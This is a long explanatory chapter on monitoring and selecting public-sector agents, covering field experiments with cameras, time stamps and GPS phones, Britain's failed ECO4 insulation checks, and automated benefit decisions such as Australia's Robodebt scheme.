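Labour inspectors can report what suits them because nobody else sees their visits. One remedy is to track where agents are and when, using cameras, time stamps or GPS phones. An alternative is to choose agents who will do the job properly without being watched. Tracking such people wastes money and may offend them, but a programme that relies on good character has little protection if it chooses the wrong people.

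### Cameras in village schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes whenever its teacher stays away. In August 2003 teachers were absent 44% of the time, although the charity rebuked persistent absentees and threatened to dismiss them.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, describe an experiment that began the next month. Teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools received a camera, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The camera printed a date and time that the teacher could not change. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work, and 50 rupees (about $1.15) for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000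 rupees a month, which a teacher with a camera earned by working 20 days.

The researchers measured attendance separately by visiting every school unannounced once a month. Over 30 months, absence averaged 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Teachers in the camera schools did no less teaching when present, and their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher after a year. After four years, attendance was still higher in the camera schools, at 72% against 61%, but the gap had roughly halved.

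Cameras and attendance pay were introduced together, but the pay rule helped the researchers separate their effects. A teacher who had worked only five of the first 20 days of a month could no longer earn a bonus until the next month began, though the camera was there throughout. When the new month began, attendance jumped among these teachers but not among those who had already been earning bonuses. The researchers' statistical model attributes the whole improvement to the money, assuming that teachers' fear of rebuke or dismissal does not also reset each month. The bonus still depended on the cameras, which made an absence almost certain to be detected, so the loss of 50 rupees was enough to deter many absences.

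### Nurses with official excuses

Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme with government nurses, which *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluated. Nurses at rural health centres used a machine to stamp the time on a register three times a day. At 33 randomly chosen centres with only one nurse, the charity monitored that nurse on Mondays. At 16 centres with two nurses, it monitored the second nurse three days a week. Similar centres without monitoring served as a comparison. Under the rules, a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and one who did so for a second month would face suspension.

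From May to October 2006, 59% of monitored nurses in the single-nurse centres were present during unannounced visits on Mondays, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. From November to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. The benefit lasted longer in the two-nurse centres, but it had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

The official records did not show the decline, because recorded absences stayed level as attendance fell. Instead, "exempt days" rose. These were days when nurses said they were doing surveys or immunisations in the field, which only their supervisors could check. Some time-stamping machines appeared to have been broken deliberately. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she got a new one, and she could delay that by staying away from the centre. The machines had raised the chance of discovery (p in the deterrence condition), but the supervisors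 had reduced the penalty (F) to almost nothing.

Banerjee and colleagues explain why the health administration undermined its own scheme. The head of the district had wanted it, but health officials had to deal with the nurses' complaints. They would have been embarrassed to ask for an end to a rule that required nurses to turn up half the time, so they made it ineffective instead. Patients put no pressure on the officials, because most people had already switched to private healers and few came to the centres even when the nurses did. In the schools, by contrast, the charity that collected the photographs also paid the teachers and wanted them to attend.

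### Phones for inspectors, flags for managers

Health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, must visit each rural clinic every month. In 2011 only 23% of clinics had received that month's visit, and doctors were present 24% of the time. In *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) tested a smartphone app that replaced the inspectors' paper forms in 18 randomly chosen districts out of 35. The app recorded the place and time of each inspection and required a photograph of the inspector with every member of staff marked present. Senior officials could see the results immediately on an online dashboard.

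After six months, 52% of clinics in districts with the app had received their monthly inspection, compared with 26% elsewhere. After a year the figures were 34% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff attendance did not clearly improve at either point.

The data had more effect when they drew a manager's attention to a particular clinic. The dashboard marked a clinic in red if more than three of its seven staff were absent during an inspection. Doctors' later attendance was 41% at clinics just over this limit and 24% at those just under it, though other staff did not respond. The effect seemed weaker where elections were less competitive. Callen, Berman and colleagues (2013) suggest in *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence* that this is because health workers rely on local politicians for good postings and then for protection.

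A much larger scheme in the same province had less success. From 2011 to 2018, Punjab's government collected monthly data on 52,000 schools and flagged groups of about 20 schools when a group fell below a threshold on a measure such as teacher attendance. The province's chief minister attended all 39 review meetings. *Command and Can't Control* (Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues, 2025) compared groups just below a threshold with groups just above it. More than doubling the average number of flags increased teacher attendance by only a tenth of a percentage point, and test scores did not noticeably improve.

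Schools without flags recovered in the same way as schools with them, but managers could easily have believed that the flags worked. If attendance in a group of schools averages 90% and varies by chance, a month below 85% will usually be followed by a better one whether or not anyone acts. The study measures the effect of extra flags, so it cannot rule out that the scheme made every official work harder. Gulzar and colleagues think it more likely that officials did not respond.

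### Do supervisors know whom to track?

The nurses' supervisors used their discretion to defeat the tracking. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors will quickly undermine incentives if they have any say in how to apply them. But supervisors may also know which staff need watching, and an experiment in Paraguay tested whether they do.

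Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs advisers who each visit about 80 farmers. In 2014 it gave some of them GPS phones, which let supervisors see where an adviser was and for how long. Pay did not depend on the results. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, called farmers to ask about visits. When advisers had no GPS phone, 27% of farmers had received a visit in the past week. The phones raised this by six percentage points, or 22%, and visits did not become noticeably shorter. The effect was just as large in a second survey in the spring of 2015, though that was less than a year after the first phones went out.

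Before assigning the phones at random, the researchers asked supervisors to name the half of their advisers who should get one. Among the named advisers, phones raised the share of farmers visited by 15.4 percentage points. Among the rest, the share fell by 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The supervisors therefore knew whom to track, although this comparison covers only 94 advisers.

Dal Bó and colleagues describe an adviser's effort as

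s = μ + ρq

where s is the share of farmers visited, μ is what the adviser would do without tracking, q is the amount of tracking and ρ is the response to it. An adviser who fears a reprimand has a positive ρ, and one who resents being watched may have a negative ρ. If some advisers have a negative ρ, tracking everyone is a mistake. By the researchers' estimates, giving phones to 75% of advisers in the supervisors' order of preference would raise visits by 7.7 points, compared with 6.4 points if everyone had one.

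The ministry could do better still, gaining nine points, if it ran an experiment to learn which kinds of adviser respond to tracking and gave phones to the 70% expected to respond most. This would also avoid possible favouritism by supervisors. Nearly all the supervisors belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to name fellow members for tracking.

### Slackers and zealots

The alternative to tracking is to employ people with a high μ. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modelled what a legislature has to offer such people. Zealots care what policy the government adopts, while slackers do not. Either can become an expert, but this takes effort, and the knowledge is of little use in another job. The legislature can reward expertise only by granting discretion. Slackers do not value discretion, so only zealots have a reason to become experts and stay. The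 legislature therefore gets expert officials who have policy aims of their own, and Gailmard and Patty conclude that officials' incentives rule out "neutral competence".

The earlier example of repair grants illustrates this. Suppose the officer wants to pay each household £2,000 more than the ministry would (b = 0.2), and must make an effort to learn what each house needs. An officer who does not learn this would want to pay every household £7,000. As before, the table measures both sides' losses by squared errors.

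| Rule | Officer's gain from learning | Ministry's loss if the officer learns | Ministry's loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Ceiling of £8,000 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.123 |
| Fixed grant of £5,000 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The ceiling is the best rule if the officer learns anyway, but it reduces the officer's incentive to learn by a quarter. If the effort is worth 0.07 to the officer, the ceiling stops the officer from learning and raises the ministry's loss from 0.040 to 0.123. A slacker gains nothing from learning under any of these rules, so a ministry that employs slackers should pay the fixed grant.

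Zealots also need to expect to stay long enough to use what they learn. Gailmard and Patty found that secure jobs help support expertise, as does giving zealots control over the issues they care about. But secure jobs also protect slackers, so Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) looked for wages and promotion standards that would separate zealots from slackers. They found that the right policy depends on whether an agency's expertise is valuable to private employers.

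### Officials biased for or against their clients

Zealots' bias is a drawback in Gailmard and Patty's model, but it can also be useful. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), Prendergast argued that a principal who cannot pay for effort should want officials whose views differ from its own, because they will work harder. Suppose that 10% of tax returns are false and that checking one takes effort an inspector values at £20. An inspector on a fixed salary will check returns only if catching an evader brings satisfaction worth at least £200. An inspector who strongly dislikes tax evaders is more likely to get that much satisfaction than one who is neutral.

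Whether agents should be biased for or against their clients depends, like the value of complaints, on whether clients and the government want the same thing. The government should therefore prefer social workers who care about clients even more than it does, but tax inspectors and police officers who are somewhat hostile to evaders and suspects.

Hostility also leads to unfair decisions. An inspector who considers missing an evader three times as bad as penalising an honest taxpayer will impose a penalty whenever the chance of guilt is above 25%, while one who considers the two errors equally bad will do so only above 50%. The principal therefore wants only a limited bias, and clients need a way to appeal.

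The principal also cannot rely on the right people to apply. In Prendergast's model, a job with power over clients attracts both the people the principal most wants to hire and those it least wants, because both groups care about the decisions. A tax office might attract people who hate evasion and others who want to let evaders off.

### Who applies for public jobs

Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested whether dishonest people want government jobs. Students in the Indian city of Bangalore rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. No one could prove that a particular student had lied, but a very high total was unlikely to be honest. Hanna and Wang reported in 2017 that students with high totals were more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who reported high totals in the same game were more often absent from work, which suggests that the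 game measures something relevant to conduct on the job.

Other researchers ran a similar test in Denmark and found the opposite: the more honest students preferred public service. A plausible explanation is that dishonest people have less to gain from a government job in Denmark, where there is little corruption, but a comparison of two countries isn't enough to establish this.

Employers can influence who applies by how they advertise. In an experiment published in 2020, Nava Ashraf and colleagues varied the advertisements used to recruit community health workers in Zambia. Some districts' advertisements stressed career prospects, and others stressed service to the community. All the recruits later learned of the same career prospects, so any difference in their work came from who had applied and been chosen. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on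 average, but the people hired from among them were more able than other recruits and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

The people Zambia hired could therefore be both ambitious and public-spirited. This depended on the selection panels picking the right applicants from a more mixed pool.

### Does checking destroy goodwill?

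Even well-chosen agents might stop caring if the principal treats them as suspects. The best-known evidence is a 2006 laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each one given up, and could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Agents gave up about 25 points on average when they chose freely, but only about 12 when the principal required at least five. When the minimum was 20, they gave almost as much as agents who chose freely, because the higher minimum forced selfish agents to give more.

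In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. Control again reduced some agents' generosity, but usually not by enough to leave the principal significantly worse off, so the effect is real but smaller than the original result suggested. It also depends on how agents interpret the control. In the original experiment, agents did not hold back when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum. A later experiment by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that agents resented a minimum less when it did not single out one agent.

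The advisers in Paraguay did not know that their supervisors had named some of them for tracking. If they had known, those named might have taken offence, and the phones might have worked less well.

There is little field evidence that tracking destroys goodwill. The Indian teachers taught as much as before when they were in class, and Paraguay's farmers were more satisfied with advisers who had phones. Visits fell among the advisers whom supervisors had not named, which is consistent with resentment but also with no effect.

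### Letting officials volunteer for an audit

If checks offend people because they are compulsory, inviting people to volunteer might avoid the problem. De La O, Gonzalez and Weitz-Shapiro tested this in *Voluntary Audits* with the audit office of Chaco, a poor province of Argentina. In July 2018 the office invited the heads of 62 schools to volunteer for an audit of their free-meals programme, and did not invite 126 other schools. The researchers randomly assigned each region an invitation rate of either 16% or 50% of the schools in the study.

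Twenty-four heads accepted, though a purely self-interested head would have had little reason to. In the regions with few invitations, invited heads later reported 0.34 points more interest in the meals programme on a four-point scale, and their schools had fewer unplanned closures in the two weeks after the audits. In the regions with many invitations, motivation fell and closures rose. De La O and colleagues suspect that heads there discussed the invitations and felt pressure to accept, so the audits no longer seemed voluntary. The acceptance rate was indeed higher there, at 43% against 25% in the regions with few invitations.

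These acceptance rates imply that only about four heads had a voluntary audit in the regions with few invitations, far too few to support a new policy. Hours worked did not measurably change in either group of regions, and the invitations had no effect on motivation across all regions combined. Voluntary audits are also unsuited to finding fraud, because dishonest officials can decline. At best they might help willing officials improve.

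### Are public servants self-interested?

Some scholars reject the standard model's assumption that agents are selfish. The political scientist John DiIulio, writing in 1994 about the US federal prison service, described staff who worked hard and took risks with no prospect of material reward, and called them "principled agents". De La O and colleagues cite research on pockets of excellence in weak states, where some offices do far better than others under the same incentives. They also asked school heads in Chaco whose opinion of their work mattered most. About 45% named parents, and only 3% named the education ministry. On this view, good officials resent checks based on the assumption that they are selfish, so such checks help to create the behaviour the model predicts.

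The usual reply is that the model requires only that agents' aims differ from the principal's, which can happen even when agents are unselfish. Doctors in the American veterans' hospitals broke the rules to help their patients, and the Boston housing staff defied an integration policy out of conviction, so a principal has reason to check both. Gailmard and Patty's zealots and Prendergast's hostile inspectors also care about more than money, and the parameter ρ in Dal Bó and colleagues' model allows for resentment.

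This answers the charge that the theory ignores other motives, but a model that can include any motive predicts little until somebody measures those motives. Most of these models also treat motivation as fixed, whereas the critics mainly argue that a workplace can strengthen or weaken it. The experiments described here support that claim only weakly, partly because few followed the same officials for long.

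### When tracking and trust work together

Suppose that a share w of agents would work well without tracking. Tracking costs c per agent, raises the output of each of the others by m, and lowers the output of each willing agent by h. Tracking everyone is worthwhile if

(1 − w)·m > w·h + c

In Paraguay, tracking raised visits by about 15.4 points among the advisers whom supervisors named and lowered them by at most a few points among the rest. If that loss was 3.6 points, and we ignore the cost of the phones, tracking everyone would raise visits overall unless more than 81% of advisers were like those the supervisors left out. Trust is a good substitute for tracking when most agents are willing to do the work, or when the principal can tell which ones are. Trust is also the better choice when a device can record only a small part of the job. For example, a time stamp shows that a nurse came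 to work, but not whether she examined anyone properly.

Checks can also help the government recruit honest people. Suppose a government job pays £20,000 and a similar private job pays £22,000. An honest person who values public service at £1,000 takes the private job, while a dishonest one who expects to gain £5,000 from bribes takes the government job. Raising government pay by £1,500 would attract both. If audits removed the expected gain from bribes, the same rise would attract only the honest applicant. Records also make it safer to give good agents more freedom. In Punjab, for example, procurement officers got more autonomy while an online system recorded the prices they paid.

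Tracking in turn depends on selection, because somebody has to act on the data. The teachers' cameras worked for years under a charity that wanted the schools open, but the nurses' time stamps failed within 16 months under officials who preferred to avoid conflict. In the Punjab clinics, doctors' attendance rose more after a red flag if the senior official who saw the flag scored better on tests of personality and public-service motivation. Callen and colleagues regard that result as speculative, but it suggests that a principal that cannot afford to choose all its agents carefully should start with the managers who receive the tracking data.

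## A British insulation scheme in which the checks failed together

Britain's Energy Company Obligation (ECO) makes the larger energy suppliers pay for insulation, heating and similar improvements, mainly in low-income households. The money comes from everyone's energy bills. ECO4, the fourth phase, began in April 2022, and the Great British Insulation Scheme, a smaller programme with wider eligibility, followed in March 2023. By March 2025 the two schemes had upgraded 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025).

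Several layers of checkers were supposed to keep the work up to standard. But auditors who visited a random sample of homes in 2025 found major faults in 98% of the external wall insulation.

### Who checked whom

| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Designs the schemes and sets the total savings that suppliers must achieve |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Decides which installations count towards each supplier's target |
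| Energy suppliers | Pay for the work |
| TrustMark, a non-profit company | Runs the quality system, keeps a record of every installation and audits a sample |
| United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), another non-profit company | Accredits the certification bodies |
| Eight certification bodies | Certify installers and audit a sample of their work |
| Assessors | Calculate each home's energy performance |
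| Coordinators | Plan each project and confirm that it meets the standard |
| Installers | Do the work, sometimes through subcontractors |

The department is the principal and the household is the client. Everyone else in the table is an agent, and most are also checkers.

The department introduced much of this system in July 2021. A government review in 2016 had recommended stricter enforcement and a standard that covered the whole home, because new insulation can cause damp in a house with poor ventilation. TrustMark took charge of the new standard and took over quality monitoring from Ofgem. When the National Audit Office interviewed the main organisations, nobody could fully explain how the system was meant to work.

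### The random audits

TrustMark warned the department about faults in external wall insulation in October 2024 and in internal wall insulation a month later. It had audited mainly risky projects, so its results could not show how common the faults were. Ofgem therefore commissioned audits of a random sample. Between June and August 2025, auditors visited 758 homes where installers had finished the work before 16 January 2025.

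| Worst fault found | External wall insulation | Internal wall insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Major, with an immediate risk to health or safety | 6% | 2% |
| Major, affecting the insulation's performance | 92% | 27% |
| Minor, but may affect performance over time | 1% | 35% |
| None | 1% | 35% |
| Estimated homes with major faults | 22,000–23,000 | 9,000–13,000 |

External insulation makes a wall thicker, and some installers had not extended the eaves to cover the extra thickness, so rain could get in. The immediate dangers included exposed live cables and gas boilers without enough ventilation, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

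The auditors reached 1,186 households, of which 428 refused a visit. People who suspected a problem may have been more likely to accept. But even if every household that refused had flawless insulation, and refusals were equally common for external and internal insulation, about 63% of external and 19% of internal insulation would have had major faults.

Inside Housing's *Victims of faulty insulation installed through government schemes* quotes the department as saying it was "categorically untrue" that there were widespread health and safety risks. The department said most of the affected homes were simply less energy-efficient than they should be. The audits partly support the department, since they found that immediate dangers were fairly rare. But the more common faults often create a risk of damp and mould, which can seriously harm health, so the reply understates the problem.

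### Coordinators who depended on installers

Suppliers paid more for projects expected to save more energy, so installers had a reason to exaggerate the savings as well as to cut costs. To prevent this, the system assigned separate roles to an assessor, who would calculate the savings, and a coordinator, who would review the plan and the finished work.

In practice, installers often hired and paid both of them, and sometimes all three worked for the same business. A coordinator who rejected a job risked losing future work from the installer, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors risked losing work before the reform of their pay. Until the department agreed a revision in 2025, the standard did not require coordinators to visit the home, so a coordinator could approve a wall without seeing it.

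### How installers could avoid audits

Certification bodies had to audit 3% to 7% of each installer's external-wall jobs and 4% to 10% of its internal-wall jobs. The higher rates applied to installers who had done badly in earlier audits. An installer could avoid the higher rates by switching to another certification body, or by using several at once, so that each knew little about the installer's record. The certification bodies' records listed fewer installations than TrustMark's, so installers may also have hidden some jobs from them.

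Together, these tricks could remove most of an installer's audits. Suppose an installer with a poor record does 200 external-wall jobs. At an audit rate of 7%, it should face 14 audits. If it reports only 100 of those jobs and moves to a new certification body that audits 3% of jobs, it faces three.

UKAS confirmed that the certification bodies had done the required number of audits, but it relied on the bodies' own records and so did not notice the jobs missing from them. TrustMark had a fuller list of jobs, which the certification bodies could not see until February 2025.

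Even 3% of the roughly 23,000 external-wall projects would have been about 700 audits, more than enough to reveal a failure rate near 98%, so low audit rates do not explain why the faults stayed hidden for so long. But TrustMark and the certification bodies classified faults differently until March 2025, which made their results hard to interpret. They also checked different things, which the National Audit Office suggests may partly explain why the certification bodies found major faults in only about half of their 4,703 extra audits of external walls. The certification bodies examined the insulation itself, while TrustMark considered its effect on the whole home.

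### When the only penalty is a repair

The low audit rates did more damage to deterrence. Suppose that an installer saves s on each job by cutting corners, that auditors examine a share p of jobs and always spot the fault, and that the only consequence is having to repair the audited home at a cost of R. In the deterrence condition, the repair is then the whole penalty, so doing the job properly pays only if

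p·R ≥ s, or R/s ≥ 1/p

| Audit rate | Repair cost needed to deter cutting corners |
|---|---|
| 3% | 33 times the saving |
| 7% | 14 times the saving |
| 20% | 5 times the saving |

TrustMark expected most external-wall repairs to cost between £5,000 and £18,000. At a 3% audit rate, an installer who cut corners on every job would expect to pay £150 to £540 per job for repairs. An installer who saved £600 a job by doing so would profit even if every repair cost £18,000. If auditors spotted only half of the faults, a repair would have to cost about 67 times the saving to make cutting corners unprofitable.

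The penalty is even weaker if the installer can avoid the repair. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their businesses to escape their liabilities and start again under a new registration.

This calculation cannot by itself explain a 98% failure rate. Internal-wall jobs had the same kinds of checks and only slightly higher audit rates, but far fewer had major faults. If greed were the only cause, careful installers would have produced more than a handful of sound external walls. Many installers probably did not know how to meet the standard. The organisations involved blamed poor skills, unregistered subcontractors and confusion over which standards applied. A stronger penalty would have given firms a reason to learn, but they would also have needed training.

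### TrustMark's £45 fee

TrustMark depended mainly on a £45 fee for each installation it registered. ECO4 installations rose from 88,505 in the scheme's first year to 308,889 in its third, so the fees would have brought in about £4 million in the first year and £14 million in the third. But TrustMark had to hire auditors and build its systems before the fees arrived. It borrowed more than £3 million from the department, and the repayments then limited what it could invest.

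TrustMark had a database from 2020 but no funding for the tools to analyse it, and each project came with over 30 forms. The tools were not all working until the second half of 2024, when TrustMark raised the alarm about the insulation. A review for the department found no evidence that anyone had modelled whether TrustMark's funding and staff could cope with the expected growth.

The fee was also the same for good and bad installations, which gave TrustMark an interest in the number of installations. It was nevertheless TrustMark that eventually reported the problem.

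### Nobody had to look for fraud

Ofgem investigated fraud only when someone else alleged it, and relied on suppliers, TrustMark and the certification bodies to raise those allegations. They were expected to report any fraud they came across, but none had a duty to look for it. Suppliers had little reason to look, because they had already paid for the installations, which counted towards their targets unless Ofgem had enough evidence to reject them. At least one certification body wanted to look for fraud but did not have access to the full project details.

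In November 2024 Ofgem estimated that businesses might have made false claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes. These claims would be worth £56 million to £165 million, or 1.3% to 3.9% of the schemes' cost. The department told Ofgem to keep processing installations unless it had very clear evidence of fraud above 2%. Ofgem later put the fraud it had identified at 1.75%.

Such a limit gives little protection when nobody is looking for fraud. If Ofgem had identified half of the fraud, the true figure would be 3.5%, well above the limit.

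ECO4's many layers of checks also gave less protection than they seemed to, because they were not independent. Coordinators relied on installers for work, certification bodies relied on installers for lists of jobs, UKAS relied on the certification bodies' records, and Ofgem and the suppliers relied on TrustMark.

### Why the warnings came late

Complaints did not reveal the problem sooner, even though households and the department both wanted warm, dry homes. Few householders can tell whether an installer has fitted insulation correctly, and damp can take time to appear. Some people complained without success. One told Ofgem that an installer's chief executive had told them not to complain because the work was free. The BBC reported individual cases of severe mould in 2024, but the department did not realise how common the faults were.

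In November 2022 the department recorded a risk that TrustMark would fail to carry out its checks properly, but rated this "very unlikely". The department had no representative on TrustMark's board and too little expertise in building. Its senior officials, who assumed that the system was working, took little interest.

The department disputes that it missed an earlier warning. TrustMark told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that it had shared audit results with the department since 2022. According to the committee's summary, reproduced by IHBC, a professional body for building conservation, the department could not defend its claim that it had received no earlier warning because it had kept no minutes of its meetings with TrustMark.

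### Grant schemes with extra checks

Two other programmes, the Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund and the Home Upgrade Grant, paid for similar work through local authorities and housing associations. They also used TrustMark's quality system. Random audits of recent rounds found major faults in 12% of external wall insulation, 10% of internal wall insulation and 10% of all measures.

The sample included only 188 wall installations, but the gap between 12% and 98% is far too large to be due to chance. It shows that installers could fit external insulation properly, and that failure on the scale of ECO4 was not inevitable under TrustMark's system.

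Comparing the schemes does not show which difference between them mattered. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), the government credits extra checks in the grant schemes, where local authorities and housing associations have to carry out their own audits and the accountancy firm PwC carries out separate ones. This is plausible, particularly for housing associations, which own the homes and will have to deal with any damp. But the installers, the houses and the way of paying for the work may also have differed, and nobody assigned homes to the schemes at random. To isolate the effect of the extra audits, the department would have to add them to a random selection of projects within one scheme.

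About 24% of the other work in the audited ECO4 and Great British Insulation Scheme homes, such as heat pumps and solar panels, had major faults, compared with 10% of all measures in the grant schemes. This other work was not a random sample, but the figures suggest that work under the two supplier-funded schemes was generally worse and that external walls had additional problems.

The comparison is also no reason for complacency about the grant schemes. Their failure rates imply that about 6,500 homes need repairs.

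### Suspensions and the committee's findings

By the end of January 2025, certification bodies had suspended 38 installers. The committee was told that these firms made up 81% of the external-wall market. By November, 22 were back at work. To return, they had to repair the faults found in an early round of audits, but they needed only a plan for their other jobs. The department could hardly exclude most of the market permanently, because it also needed those firms to carry out the repairs.

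In its January 2026 report, the committee called the schemes a "clear and catastrophic failure". It found the system so complicated that it was almost bound to fail, and questioned why the government had replaced an earlier system that seemed to work reasonably well. Ofgem had reported an 11% failure rate in audits of the previous phase, ECO3, but those audits did not use a representative sample and applied different standards, so they are weak evidence that the old system was better.

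The committee pointed out that installers could still appoint the coordinators who checked their work. It wanted the department to stop funding wall insulation unless someone independent, competent and accountable checked every project. The government rejected this in April 2026, citing the better results of the grant schemes. It accepted that checkers in future schemes should be entirely independent and set a target date of summer 2027. That depends partly on changes to the industry standards, which a separate steering group decides.

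The government has already made some changes. Coordinators must now visit the site of any high-risk job, an installer can no longer use several certification bodies for the same type of work, and Ofgem can reject new installations that fail the quality standards. The last change addresses the repair-only problem most directly, if suppliers refuse to pay for rejected work or recover the money from the installer.

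### Finding and repairing the homes

The repair rate depends heavily on which homes are counted. In July 2025 a minister stated that installers had repaired 90% of the poor work found in TrustMark's initial audits (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By September they had fully repaired 2,934 homes, which was 47% of those found to have major faults across all audits so far, but less than 10% of the estimated total.

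TrustMark now offers an audit to every household with external wall insulation from the two schemes, and aims to finish by May 2027. In June, the minister told Parliament that TrustMark had contacted over 9,000 properties since January and completed over 3,000 audits (McCluskey, 2026, *Energy Company Obligation*). If only one in three households contacted has an audit, contacting all of the roughly 20,000 homes that TrustMark thought in November 2025 still had faults would leave about 13,000 unchecked.

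The share may rise. *PAC report on energy efficiency installations* (Brearley, 2026), a letter from the department's most senior official, describes meetings at mosques, churches and temples, with translators, and door-to-door visits in five towns and cities. More households there accepted audits afterwards.

For internal walls, the department relies mostly on complaints. It is writing to all the households, and those with concerns can phone Ofgem, which passes their details to TrustMark. TrustMark then decides whether an audit is needed. This will miss faults that people cannot see. The government's advice page, *Insulation check*, makes complaints less likely by telling these households that "no action should be required", although 29% of internal wall insulation had major faults.

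Installers have to pay for repairs, and if an installer has closed or refuses, a guarantee should cover up to £20,000. This is enough for most simple repairs but not always for the damage caused by faulty work. The Independent's *Thousands of homeowners left in limbo over botched energy scheme* describes a woman in East Sussex who faced a bill of more than £40,000 after her contractor went into administration. In September 2026, Pirani (2026), in *Climate action*, reported that her house was still damp and cold, and that campaigners thought repairs were far too slow. Ministers have promised that no household will have to pay, but the committee did not find the department's plan for costs above the guarantee credible.

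### Fraud inquiries and reform

The committee also suspected that fraud was higher than Ofgem's figure and urged the department to refer it to the Serious Fraud Office. The government declined, saying that Ofgem could already make referrals and had done so. Investigators arrested four people and searched six sites on 22 April 2026, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*. They suspect that three companies defrauded energy suppliers of at least £44 million by claiming for little or no work. One of the three, JJ Crump, completely denies the allegations, as Building's *JJ Crump said all work carried out under failed ECO 4 scheme* (2026) reports.

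The government is closing ECO, and its Warm Homes Plan will fund home improvements in other ways. New Economy Brief's *A Luke-Warm Homes Plan* (2026) describes the plan as a £15 billion scheme to upgrade 5 million homes by 2030. A new Warm Homes Agency may oversee quality, and the department has agreed that one body should be responsible for preventing and detecting fraud. The department is aiming for summer 2028 for both reforms, so installers may have upgraded many of those homes before the new checks begin.

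## Public programmes that hand decisions to software and AI

Human coordinators and auditors missed the faults in British insulation. Governments now use software to carry out some checks and make some decisions. Software has no clients to lose and no motive to avoid trouble, but people choose what it calculates, and any mistake they make applies to every case.

### From caseworkers to system designers

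Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers took over decisions on Dutch student grants. Officials once decided each application and knew many of the students. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, or refuse a student who arrived at the office by car. By the early 1980s a computer proposed the decision and officials "merely pressed a button" to accept it. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone, and an official looked at the case only if the student objected.

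Discretion had moved to the system's designers and their legal advisers. They had to turn the law into exact instructions, so they had to choose definitions for its vaguer terms. An administrative court rejected their version of the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis asked who checks these designers and who they answer to.

They also saw benefits in automation. An official could be influenced by looking out of the window and seeing who had come by car, but a computer could not. Research in similar agencies also found that decisions supported by such systems were more often legally sound. However, the systems were rigid. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if a road sign had been missing, but the automated system did not allow this.

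Automation also changes how errors are spread. If 500 caseworkers each decide 400 claims a year and one in 50 misreads a rule, 10 caseworkers make 4,000 wrong decisions. If software decides all 200,000 claims and its designer has the same 2% chance of misreading the rule, the average is also 4,000 wrong decisions, but the actual number is either zero or 200,000. An error on that scale should be easy to find, because almost any sample of cases will contain it. In Australia and the Netherlands, people did find the errors, but the programmes still went on for years.

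### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's banking regulator. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave annual income. The department's software spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings unless they supplied better evidence.

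Averaging income over the year created false debts for people with irregular work. For example, someone might earn $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their income would average $750 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the software would calculate an overpayment of $300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $3,900 in all, even though the person owed nothing.

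Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and affected more than 440,000 people. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the government promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. After a settlement in September 2025, total redress came to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion of debts that the government cancelled or refunded.

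The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, tribunal, ombudsman and privacy regulator who might have stopped the scheme. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, the commissioner found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on to the Department of Human Services at the time.

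Some staff also had doubts about the scheme. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared the concern but felt pressured to proceed. Other officials told the commission that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

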